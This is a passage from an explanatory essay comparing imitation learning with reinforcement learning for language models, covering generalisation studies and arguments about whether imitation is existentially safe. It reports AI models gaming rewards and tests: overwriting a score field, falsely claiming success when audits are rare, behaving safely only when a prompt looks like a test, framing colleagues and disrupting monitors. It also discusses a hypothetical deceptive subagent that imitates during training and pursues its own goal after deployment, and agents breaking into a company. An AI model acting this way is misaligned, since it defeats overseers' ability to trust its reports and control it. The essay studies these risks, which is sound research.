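Reward modelling reduces one kind of causal confusion, because a reward model that detected near misses would penalise a driving policy that relied on its own brake light. The demonstrator's past actions also matter less because the policy no longer has to predict them.

But the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, just as a cloned policy learns from a fixed set of demonstrations. Reward modelling therefore moves much of the confusion from the network that chooses actions to the network that scores them. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour could correct the reward, much as DAgger corrects a cloned policy by asking the expert what to do in situations the policy has reached. If someone compared a spoon behind the head with one at the mouth, their answer would contradict the signed-distance reward. Tien and colleagues suggest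 that collecting comparisons repeatedly in this way is promising.

Moving the error to the reward can also change the kind of failure. Most of the confused cloned policies stopped, stalled or fell over. The feeding robot accurately moved the spoon to the wrong place because RL had trained it to, which is much closer to a goal failure. Even a correct reward model wouldn't rule out such failures, since the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. A system trained with a learned reward can therefore go wrong either when it learns the reward or when it learns the policy.

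None of this establishes that reward modelling is riskier than cloning. Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true reward but didn't train a cloned policy, so we can't tell from their success rates which method would have done better. A fairer test could use the same runs to train one policy by cloning the highest-ranked runs and another on a reward fitted to all the comparisons, then check whether each failure was incoherent behaviour or skilful pursuit of the wrong goal.

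## Do language models generalise better from reinforcement learning than from imitation?

Most researchers who compare supervised fine-tuning with other ways of fine-tuning language models measure accuracy rather than goals. They train a model on one version of a task and test it on another, such as a card game with a changed rule. A model that relies on a spurious feature should lose accuracy on the new version, but models can also lose accuracy for other reasons.

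These studies compare SFT with three different alternatives.

| Method | What the model learns from | Does it practise? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Recorded answers to copy | no |
| Direct preference training | Recorded answers marked as better or worse | no |
| RL on a learned reward | Its own answers, scored by a reward model | yes |
| RL on checked answers | Its own answers, scored by a program | yes |

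A result for one alternative to imitation may not hold for another. A learned reward can contain errors that the model can exploit, as in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, whereas a program that checks arithmetic is much harder to exploit.

### Planted spurious features

The most direct test is *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which compares SFT with direct preference training. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama chat models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each training example had a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the researchers planted a spurious pattern in either 10 or 90 per cent of the examples. SFT trained the models to copy the preferred answers. DPO trained them on the pairs, and KTO, a related method, trained them on answers marked individually as good or bad.

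Some patterns were irrelevant details that appeared only in preferred answers. In questions about a passage of text, for example, the preferred answers contained a date or a common word such as "was". Other patterns narrowed the range of answers. In school mathematics problems, an extra division at the end kept every answer between 1 and 5. In the "omission" task, the preferred response was always "no answer".

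The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models. The first number in each cell is for 10 per cent planted examples and the second for 90 per cent.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Mathematics: common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Passage: common word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
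| Passage: date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Passage: answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Passage: omission | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: tiny vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

In two further tasks, which required special words at the ends of sentences, SFT scored zero throughout and the best DPO average was 13.3.

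DPO and KTO did better than SFT in mathematics, by 11 to 26 points. SFT did better on questions about passages, except when 90 per cent of the examples taught it to give no answer. Most of these gaps were already present when only 10 per cent of the examples were planted, so we can learn little from them about spurious features.

The change from 10 to 90 per cent is more informative. Averaged over all nine tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points for SFT, 1.5 for KTO and 0.6 for DPO. Omission accounts for almost all of the difference between the methods, since without it each lost about a third of a point on average.

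SFT's collapse on omission follows directly from the cloning objective. If nine in ten demonstrations say "no answer" and the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions, it minimises its loss by giving that response a probability of 0.9 every time. The result is therefore weak evidence about subtler shortcuts.

SFT also made three passes through the data to DPO's one, with a learning rate nearly seven times as high. DPO's accuracy on passages stayed between 30.1 and 31.1 per cent in seven of eight conditions, perhaps because the training barely changed the model. The experiment therefore can't distinguish resistance to spurious features from a general failure to learn.

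Even the 90 per cent datasets contained exceptions to the planted pattern. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models resist spurious correlations by generalising from a small number of counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, they did as badly as models trained from scratch. The exceptions may therefore explain why the planted words and dates did so little harm under any method. Planting the pattern in every example would be a harder test, closer to CoinRun, where the coin was always in the same place.

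### Reinforcement learning on a learned reward

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RL from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a learned reward. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons, and then applied RL to the SFT model. They tested the models on new Reddit posts and on news articles, and GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary.

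The RL model won more often than the SFT model on both Reddit and news, but both models did worse on news, by similar amounts. Suppose that SFT wins 40 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 20 per cent on news, while RL wins 60 and 40 per cent. Both models drop 20 points, so RL would have improved the model's summaries without making it more robust to the shift from Reddit to news.

Kirk and colleagues also tested models that follow general instructions. On a varied set of instructions from other sources, the SFT and RL models again lost similar amounts of performance. On instructions whose steps built on one another, the RL model lost much less. They describe the results as mixed once performance on familiar inputs is taken into account, with RL's advantage clearest under the most difficult shift.

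RL also made the model's answers less varied. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries of the same post, the RL model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts also became more alike, though to a lesser extent, which suggests that the model had settled into a particular style. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies the same problem in RL on checked answers.

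Later theory supports the idea that learned rewards can generalise, but under restrictive conditions. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the data covers those features well enough. They prove a bound on the generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as much data halves the bound. The coverage condition is the difficult one, since the learned rewards in the feeding task failed in positions that the comparisons hardly covered.

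### New rules and new surroundings

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with RL in which the reward came from checking the model's answers. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that processes images and text, on two tasks whose rules they could change.

The first task was a card game in which the model had to use the values of four cards, each exactly once, to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. For example, a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2 add up to 24 if the king counts as 10. If it counts as 13, the sum is 27, and one correct answer is 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4.

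In the second task, the model followed directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to use relative ones, such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and an image version. In the image versions, the researchers also changed the appearance between training and testing, from black cards to red ones in the first task and from routes in New York to routes in other cities in the second.

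The researchers first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows performance (%) in the changed conditions.

| Task and change | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards in images, new rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
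| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved performance in every row, while more SFT made it worse. In the card game, neither method trained the model on the new rule. A model could earn full reward in training while ignoring the sentence that stated the value of a king, so the reward was as ambiguous as the demonstrations. RL's advantage must therefore have come from something other than a less ambiguous training signal.

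In some rows, much of the gap comes from damage done by SFT. Before further training, the model followed the new directions in text 80.8 per cent of the time. RL raised this by 11 points, while further SFT almost eliminated the ability. The starting model had already been through SFT, so a developer could have avoided most of that damage by stopping there. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes a related objection, that many comparisons test whether fine-tuning damages existing abilities rather than whether it teaches new ones that generalise. The result for new cities is stronger evidence for RL, because an increase from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent can't come from preserving existing abilities.

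Practice in correcting mistakes seems to have helped. The model could make several attempts at each problem, and after each one it received the result of a program's check on whether the answer was acceptable. In the text version of the card game, RL with the same amount of computation improved performance under the new rule by 0.48 points when the model had one attempt and by 5.99 points when it had ten.

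Chu and colleagues also found that RL depended on SFT. When they applied RL directly to the original model, every run failed, because the model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rule when the model had already had too much SFT. Their comparison therefore tests RL that follows a suitable amount of imitation.

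### Lower accuracy and wrong goals

A model can lose accuracy under distribution shift without having learned a wrong goal. The navigation model that scored 1.3 per cent was probably still giving compass directions, which the new instructions didn't allow. A habit carried over from training would explain this without assuming that the model has a goal.

The card game could produce something closer to a goal failure. A model that correctly makes 24 by counting every king as 10 is playing competently by the old rule. If a little tuning would let it play by the new rule, its behaviour fits Shah and colleagues' definition. But a model that makes arithmetic mistakes also fails the test, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two. Researchers could separate them by counting how many wrong answers would have been right under the old rule. Doing this for both SFT and RL models would let them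 compare rates of goal failure, at least for this game.

A model can also keep its accuracy while pursuing an unintended goal. For example, a model that solves every problem in order to please its examiner would pass all these tests. The experiments on emergent misalignment therefore used questions about the model's intentions and values.

### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Several later papers argue that earlier comparisons used poor training data for SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's apparent failure to generalise to fixed instructions. If every training example states the same rule, a model can do well without using it. Varying the instructions removed this shortcut, and the SFT models then followed instructions that were not in the training data. This resembles the fix in CoinRun, where the researchers moved the coin in a few training levels.

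Varied instructions don't teach a model to solve harder problems. In the paper, adding written reasoning to the demonstrations improved results on larger versions of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and on arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers or five cards. With both changes, SFT matched or surpassed the RL baselines on these tasks. A fair comparison would also give RL varied instructions, since variety can help either method.

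*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* notes that Chu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without long written reasoning, while another influential study trained only briefly. It is hard to choose how long to train, because Chu and colleagues' models got worse with more SFT, while other models may need more of it before they generalise. The paper also describes attempts to change the SFT objective.

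*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better in models that process images and text, but attributes this to the data each method learns from. It proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap. Part of the reason is visible in a common RL method called GRPO. For each problem, the model makes several attempts, and the weight of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

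where $r_i$ is its reward. Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. Each correct attempt gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem teaches the model nothing. RL therefore learns mainly from problems that the model sometimes solves, whereas ordinary SFT copies the answer to every problem in its dataset.

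### Matching the amount of data

In the most detailed reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that RL usually trains a model on far more answers than SFT does. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. During RL, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and a program checked the final answers. They then tested the model on mathematics and on 12 other benchmarks, covering science, planning, common sense and other languages.

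For SFT, they collected answers from the finished RL model and from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. SFT used one correct answer per problem in the first comparison and about 138,000 answers in the last, as many as RL had used. The table gives the average score on the 12 benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Training | One answer per problem | As many answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 36.7 |
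| SFT on the RL model's answers | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| SFT on the best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the starting model's score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one answer per problem was about as good as RL at mathematics but clearly worse in other areas. SFT on the RL model's answers did about as well as RL when both used the same number of answers.

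The best mixture's lead over RL is too small to show that SFT is better, so it is safer to conclude that the two are equal. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a difference of 0.6 could easily be chance. The researchers trained each model only once, and they chose the best mixture by comparing several on the same benchmarks. When they repeated the experiment with another starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. That mixture took half of its answers from the RL model, compared with 90 per cent in the best mixture for the first model.

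The changes were also uneven across benchmarks. RL improved the starting model by 10 points on average, and 4 of the 12 benchmarks account for nearly 9 of those points. One was MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where RL raised the score from 9.2 to 45.7. After SFT on one answer per problem from Qwen3-14B, the score was 1.1. Random guessing would score about 10, so lost knowledge can't be the main reason for the 1.1. The model probably often failed to give its answer in a form that the grading program could recognise. Part of what counts as generalisation in these comparisons may therefore be the ability to finish an answer in the right format.

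Hou and colleagues checked whether the extra data or the extra computation was responsible. They trained for three passes on the 39,623 correct answers, which takes almost as much computation as one pass on the full set. The result was worse than with the full set, so training on more distinct answers helped more than repeating the same ones.

Larger datasets also contained more of the rare solution methods. The researchers had another language model label the methods in each answer, such as proof by contradiction or pattern recognition, and found 138. In later tests, a model trained on answers that used only the more common methods used the rare ones less than a model trained on the ordinary mixture. On MMLU-Pro, its correct answers contained 40 uses of rare methods, compared with 108 for the other model. This shows that the training data affected which methods the model used, but not how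 much of the improvement in accuracy came from the rare methods.

They also analyse a simplified network in which each question has several correct answers, one common in the demonstrations and the rest rare. They prove that SFT may fail on new problems that require one of the rare answers, whereas RL learns all the correct answers about equally. This seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that RL reduces variety. A model earns the same reward for correctness whether it divides its answers evenly between two correct methods or always uses one. In the simplified network, the even balance results from the starting point and a single training step, and longer training of a real model may not preserve it.

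### Training on the model's own answers

One proposed cause of RL's advantage is that the model trains on its own outputs, including its mistakes, much as a learner does in DAgger.

Hou and colleagues' results support part of this explanation. The RL model started as the same network as the student, so its answers should resemble the student's own more closely than Qwen3-14B's do. SFT on the RL model's answers scored 3.8 points higher than SFT on Qwen3-14B's with one answer per problem, and 7 points higher with equal numbers of answers. But the student matched RL by training on a fixed set of answers, so it didn't need to practise by writing its own. Zhang, Gai and colleagues similarly found no benefit from letting the student write its own answers when the teachers had been copies of the student before RL.

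In both studies, however, the student copied answers from another model that RL had already shaped. The results therefore show that SFT can pass on the benefits of RL, not that RL was unnecessary. SFT on a model's own unimproved answers may help less. In Anthropic's first attempt to remove blackmail, training Claude on its own filtered transcripts reduced misconduct only modestly.

A cleaner test would train a fresh copy of the student on the correct answers that the student wrote during RL, excluding any from the finished RL model. This would show how much of the benefit comes from selecting the model's own good answers.

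The choice of problems may also matter. When Hou and colleagues limited SFT to the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL, it scored better outside mathematics than when they used a larger set that included problems it had never solved. They suggest that training a model to copy answers to problems it cannot solve can harm generalisation. This fits the evidence that SFT on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to invent answers.

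### Smaller departures from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that RL forgets less because it tends to find solutions close to the model it started from. To see why this might happen, suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar method with probability 0.40 and by an unfamiliar method with probability 0.01, and otherwise gets it wrong. In eight attempts, it has only about an 8 per cent chance of trying the unfamiliar method, so RL will mostly reinforce the familiar one. SFT on a teacher who always uses the unfamiliar method would instead push the model towards a method it almost never uses.

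The size of the change has a standard measure, the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the new model $\pi$. Of all the models that always answer correctly, the closest one keeps the starting model's relative preferences among correct answers, and its distance is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=-\log \pi_0(\text{correct}).$$

In the example, this distance is $-\log 0.41$, or about 0.9. For a model that always uses the unfamiliar method, it is $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6. Both models always solve this problem, but the second has changed much more, which may disturb abilities that the problem doesn't test.

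This would explain why Chu and colleagues' navigation model lost its ability to use relative directions after SFT but kept it after RL. It also fits the finding that copying the RL model gave better results than copying Qwen3-14B. But those results fit the first explanation equally well, because answers like the student's own also require smaller changes, and neither experiment distinguishes between the two explanations.

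Staying close to the starting model isn't always better, though. When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty for departing from the SFT model, their RL model performed worse and its answers became less varied. The best mixtures in Hou and colleagues' experiments also included some answers from the more distant source. Small changes help when the starting model already has the right ability, but they may also preserve its faults, such as reliance on a spurious feature.

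If forgetting depends on how much the model changes, a model should also forget less under SFT with a penalty on departures from the original model, a lower learning rate or an earlier stop. Azarbal and colleagues' experiments with harmful medical advice give some support to this, since a similar penalty limited the side effects of SFT better than mixing in good examples did.

### Checking an answer and producing one

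Another explanation, from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In the card game, for example, four numbers can form up to 7,680 expressions, counting different orders, operations and arrangements of brackets. Finding one that equals 24 may take a long search, but checking a proposed answer takes only three calculations.

A learned reward could have an advantage over SFT because a rule for checking answers may be much simpler than a rule for producing them. A network could therefore learn the checking rule correctly from fewer examples, and RL would then use it to find good answers, including ones that no demonstration contained. SFT has to learn the harder rule directly from the demonstrations.

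Kirk and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each text and used the reward model to pick the best one. The chosen summaries were better than the RL model's on both Reddit posts and news, although the SFT model had written them without any further training. The reward model's choices matched people's 75.8 per cent of the time on Reddit and 71.6 per cent on news. People also agreed with each other less about the news summaries, so the reward model may not have become any less accurate. These results are some evidence that the ability to judge summaries generalised better from Reddit to news than the ability to write them.

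With general instructions, however, RL did better than picking the best of 16 samples, so practice may have helped there. Judging a task also isn't always easier to learn than doing it. The reward network for scratching a person's arm never learned to combine the conditions for a proper scratch, although RL on the true reward produced a policy that could do the task.

The explanation is different for RL on checked answers. The developer supplies the checking program, so the model doesn't have to learn it. The program can check any answer the model tries, which gives RL information that the demonstrations lack.

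One result from Hou and colleagues suggests that this information is only part of the explanation. About 71 per cent of the answers in their largest SFT datasets were wrong, and SFT trained the student to copy them just as it did the correct ones. Adding the wrong answers still improved performance outside mathematics, which the researchers suggest is because wrong answers often contain correct steps. The student therefore improved without being told which answers were right, although most of the answers in the most successful datasets came from a model that had already been trained with the checking program.

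The advantage of checking also depends on what the developer wants to check. A program can check whether an expression equals 24, but not whether an assistant is honest or cares about the user's interests. For those aims, the reward has to come from a person's judgment or a learned reward model, and a convincing falsehood may be easier to produce than to detect.

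## Could imitation-only training be the safer choice?

One reason to think imitation might be the safer method is that a model trained only to imitate gets no reward for a convincing falsehood. Another is that a faithful copy of a person would do only the kinds of things people do, and no person has caused human extinction.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue from faithful copying that a highly advanced system trained by supervised learning to imitate humans is very unlikely to gain total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenceless, and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that gained control and then caused or allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable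 from a person, and an advanced system will probably imitate well.

Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe must carefully justify every step of the story. Their claim is narrow, since people commit blackmail and fraud, and an imitator that blackmailed someone could still be imitating people well.

### Ability or will?

Vasco Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but called the argument weak. He wrote that nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. Barnett thinks imitators are safe mainly because they are unlikely to become that powerful. He considers this a poor long-term guarantee, since almost any system is safe if it is weak enough.

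Grilo replied that most people lose interest in gaining more once they have plenty. Someone who received $10 million would have little reason to take risks to reach $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that attitude. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people wanted the $10 trillion without the broad consent of others. Neither had data, but Barnett's objection weakens the argument about control. The argument about extinction is stronger, because Barnett is also fairly confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want to cause extinction.

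### A hidden agent inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments that an imitator could cause extinction. One adapts the idea of deceptive alignment from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). In this argument, training produces a network that contains a "subagent", a part with its own goal. The subagent knows that it is running on a computer on Earth and that training will change its weights if the network's output differs from what a human would do. To protect its goal, it makes the network imitate well throughout training, then acts on the goal after deployment. Both this network and an honest imitator would fit the training data.

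Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper are about RL, so they don't show that the same thing could happen in imitation learning. They also dispute two steps of the argument.

The concern that a subagent might plan for deployment depends on an assumption about what it believes. Training would produce a subagent only if it helped the network predict human actions, and everything relevant to a prediction happens between the input and the output. The subagent has never observed its choices affecting the outside world, and it does not need to believe it will still exist after the next weight update. To plan for deployment, it would need extra beliefs that do not improve its predictions.

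This reply is less convincing for language models, whose training text describes neural networks, training and deployment. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect advanced models to learn to use such information consistently. But they expect this partly because it would increase an RL-trained model's reward, and that reason doesn't apply to a model trained only by imitation.

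The other disputed step is the claim that the subagent can protect its weights. During training, its only important job is to approve the imitation, and a fixed "yes" would work just as well. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to replace the subagent, or to reuse its part of the network for something that improves predictions.

A simplified network shows what this reply depends on. Suppose the network gives the human's action the probability

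$$\pi=g\,\pi_h+(1-g)\,\pi_s,$$

where $\pi_h$ is the probability from the part that imitates, $\pi_s$ is the probability from the subagent's own plan, and $g$ is how strongly the subagent approves the imitation. If $g=\sigma(z)$, with $\sigma$ the same S-shaped function as in the formula for ties, then training pushes on $z$ with strength

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi}{\partial z}=g(1-g)\,\frac{\pi_h-\pi_s}{\pi}.$$

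With $\pi_h=0.6$ and $\pi_s=0.001$, this is about 0.01 when $g$ is 0.99 and about 0.0001 when $g$ is 0.9999. Training therefore puts almost no direct pressure on a subagent that almost always approves. Training can remove the subagent only by putting the subagent's weights to better use or by favouring simpler networks. Both seem plausible while the imitation is still imperfect, but neither is certain.

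Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. If the subagent shares its weights with the part that imitates, training can't simply repurpose those weights. They still expect the subagent to fade, just as a network trained on both images and sound would lose its skill with sound if it were later trained only on images.

### Would an imitator plan too well?

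David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a different worry. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a good imitator will probably learn to plan, but it may not learn exactly how people do it. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. It could then seek power as a means to whatever goal it had. Krueger is very uncertain how much this matters and notes that mistakes in imitating people may be relatively harmless.

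Cohen and Hutter call their version of this the simplicity of optimality argument. "Achieve X" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule, and the surest way to achieve X may be to take control of everything. They reply that a predictor has to fit all its data. Even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't act like an agent that would first take over the world to make sure the paper was good. If a predictor assumed that people plan optimally in a few contexts and like humans in the rest, its rule would be more complicated than if it assumed they always plan like humans. A developer also couldn't collect only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognise them.

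Cohen and Hutter also consider a looser version, in which the two rules are so similar that the learner settles on the wrong one. They don't attribute this version to Krueger, although it resembles the example in his post. They answer that training scores each rule on its own predictions, so an advanced learner would probably make the small correction.

Marty and colleagues' formula for the total number of bits a rule needs supports this answer. Suppose the unlimited planner takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the human-like rule but needs an extra 0.01 bits to predict each human action. The human-like rule then needs fewer bits in total after 100,000 actions, which is very few compared with the amount of text a language model learns from.

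The calculation only works if the recordings include situations where the two planners would act differently, because otherwise the extra loss is zero. An unlimited planner with no chance of seizing power might act much like an ambitious employee. But people also get tired, change their minds and settle for good enough, so ordinary data should show the difference. Cohen and Hutter are more convincing here, at least for a fully trained imitator. A network might still learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, which would matter if its developer let it act at that stage.

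### Good imitation under distribution shift

Both replies depend on the assumption that an advanced imitator would imitate well wherever it acts. Causal confusion is a reason to doubt this. De Haan and colleagues' cloned policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings but still acted badly when they were run. An imitator in a position to control humanity would face an extreme distribution shift, because no person has ever been in that position.

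Cohen and Hutter could answer that an error is different from a plan. A car that won't move off at traffic lights imitates a driver poorly, but it isn't dangerous in the way that a system taking control of humanity would be. Taking control would require a long series of well-chosen actions while people tried to stop it. If it took 20 unusual decisions, and each had an independent one in ten chance of being made correctly by accident, the probability of getting all 20 right would be $10^{-20}$.

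That calculation assumes the errors are independent. They wouldn't be if the imitator had learned a wrong goal, or had taken on a malicious persona after SFT on insecure code or bad advice, because its actions would then tend in the same direction. Cohen and Hutter consider a model that continues a story in which an AI takes over the world. They argue that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a story that imitates their writing wouldn't contain a plan that works. By the same reasoning, a malicious persona would be about as capable as the people it imitates, though it could still do serious harm.

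In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do. They prove an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted throughout, and show that the imitator quickly comes to ask less often. The result holds even if the environment doesn't restart after a mistake. This is close to the guarantee Cohen and Hutter's argument needs, but like DAgger, it depends on the demonstrator being available to answer.

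### No reward to exploit

An RL policy can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward, which is called reward hacking. Behavioural cloning penalises a policy for putting probability on actions that a demonstrator wouldn't take, so it doesn't encourage the policy to search for them. A cloned policy can still use spurious features, but this usually leads to mistakes rather than new strategies. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

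Learning to exploit a reward may also change a model's behaviour more widely. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers told models about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained them by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. Models that learned to hack these tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

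Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS on programming problems with three deliberate weaknesses in the scoring. In one version, the prompt described the hacks but told the model not to use them, and all four models learned to hack under most settings. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, and the RL prompts gave no hints. Only the Olmo models learned to hack in that version.

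The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses from the four Olmo runs that used documents without hints. The overall figure averages six tests.

| Model and run | Overall | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 | 65.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 | 25.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
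| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 1.5 |

In the first run, the test about framing a colleague accounts for more than four-fifths of the overall score, so the misalignment was much narrower than 12.8 per cent might suggest. The researchers also ran the same RL with the hacks disabled as a baseline. The larger Olmo model was significantly more misaligned than its baseline, but the result for the smaller one was less clear because its baseline had also become somewhat more misaligned. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, the larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned. They conclude that hacking appeared consistently but wider misalignment did not.

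Golechha and colleagues also found that training on the documents alone, before any RL, made the larger model in each family more misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. Training on documents is text prediction, so some of the misalignment in Golechha and colleagues' experiments came from imitation.

Models can also find exploits without hints. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* (2026) describes four "vulnerability games", training tasks with a built-in loophole. In one, models received harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. Under RL, they learned to rely on this spurious feature, behaving safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely otherwise. In another, models rewarded for word overlap wrote summaries that scored well but were less useful. In a third, models could change the field that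 recorded their score, and did so instead of solving the task.

In the remaining game, models answered questions and reported whether their own answers were correct, with occasional audits. For example, a false claim of success might score 1 point if nobody checks and lose 5 points in an audit, while admitting an error scores 0. With audits 5 per cent of the time, false claims would gain 0.70 points on average, which is better than admitting an error. With audits 20 per cent of the time, they would lose 0.20 points on average. When audits were rare, the models in the experiment learned to claim success whether or not their answers were correct.

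IBM Research says the models found some of these exploits by chance and RL then reinforced them. The exploits also transferred to new tasks. The researchers built the loopholes into the games, and the article gives no failure rates, so the games show how RL can teach a model to cheat but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

### What imitation copies and what it can't reach

When the IBM researchers fine-tuned a "student" model on the outputs of a model that had learned to cheat, the student also cheated more. Imitation prevents a model from discovering exploits through reward, but the model can still copy them from its demonstrations. A developer who uses another model's answers as demonstrations may pass on faults that the other model learned through RL.

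Human demonstrators have faults as well. A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people, and hence imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. In the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Geoffrey Miller objected that some extremists want mass death, and that a system trained to imitate them could threaten human extinction. Grilo replied that such groups probably can't afford the most powerful models. That may be true of training one from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing open model costs far less.

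Imitation may also be too limited to compete. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that even a perfect imitator can improve on its source only in speed and consistency. It concludes that imitation is unlikely to remain competitive, though imitators might help with research on aligning other systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it learned from.

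*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues, against Barnett, that an imitator could have superhuman abilities even if each of its decisions resembled a human one. A language model learns from almost all written text, so it can combine knowledge that no single person has. It can also work faster than a person, use search tools and run as many copies. If imitators did have superhuman abilities, Barnett's reason for thinking them safe would no longer apply, and their safety would depend on how faithfully they had copied human motives.

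Developers of the most capable models add RL to imitation training, often with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation-trained model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can become unreliable when the imitation-trained model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, which weighs many possible explanations of that person's behaviour.

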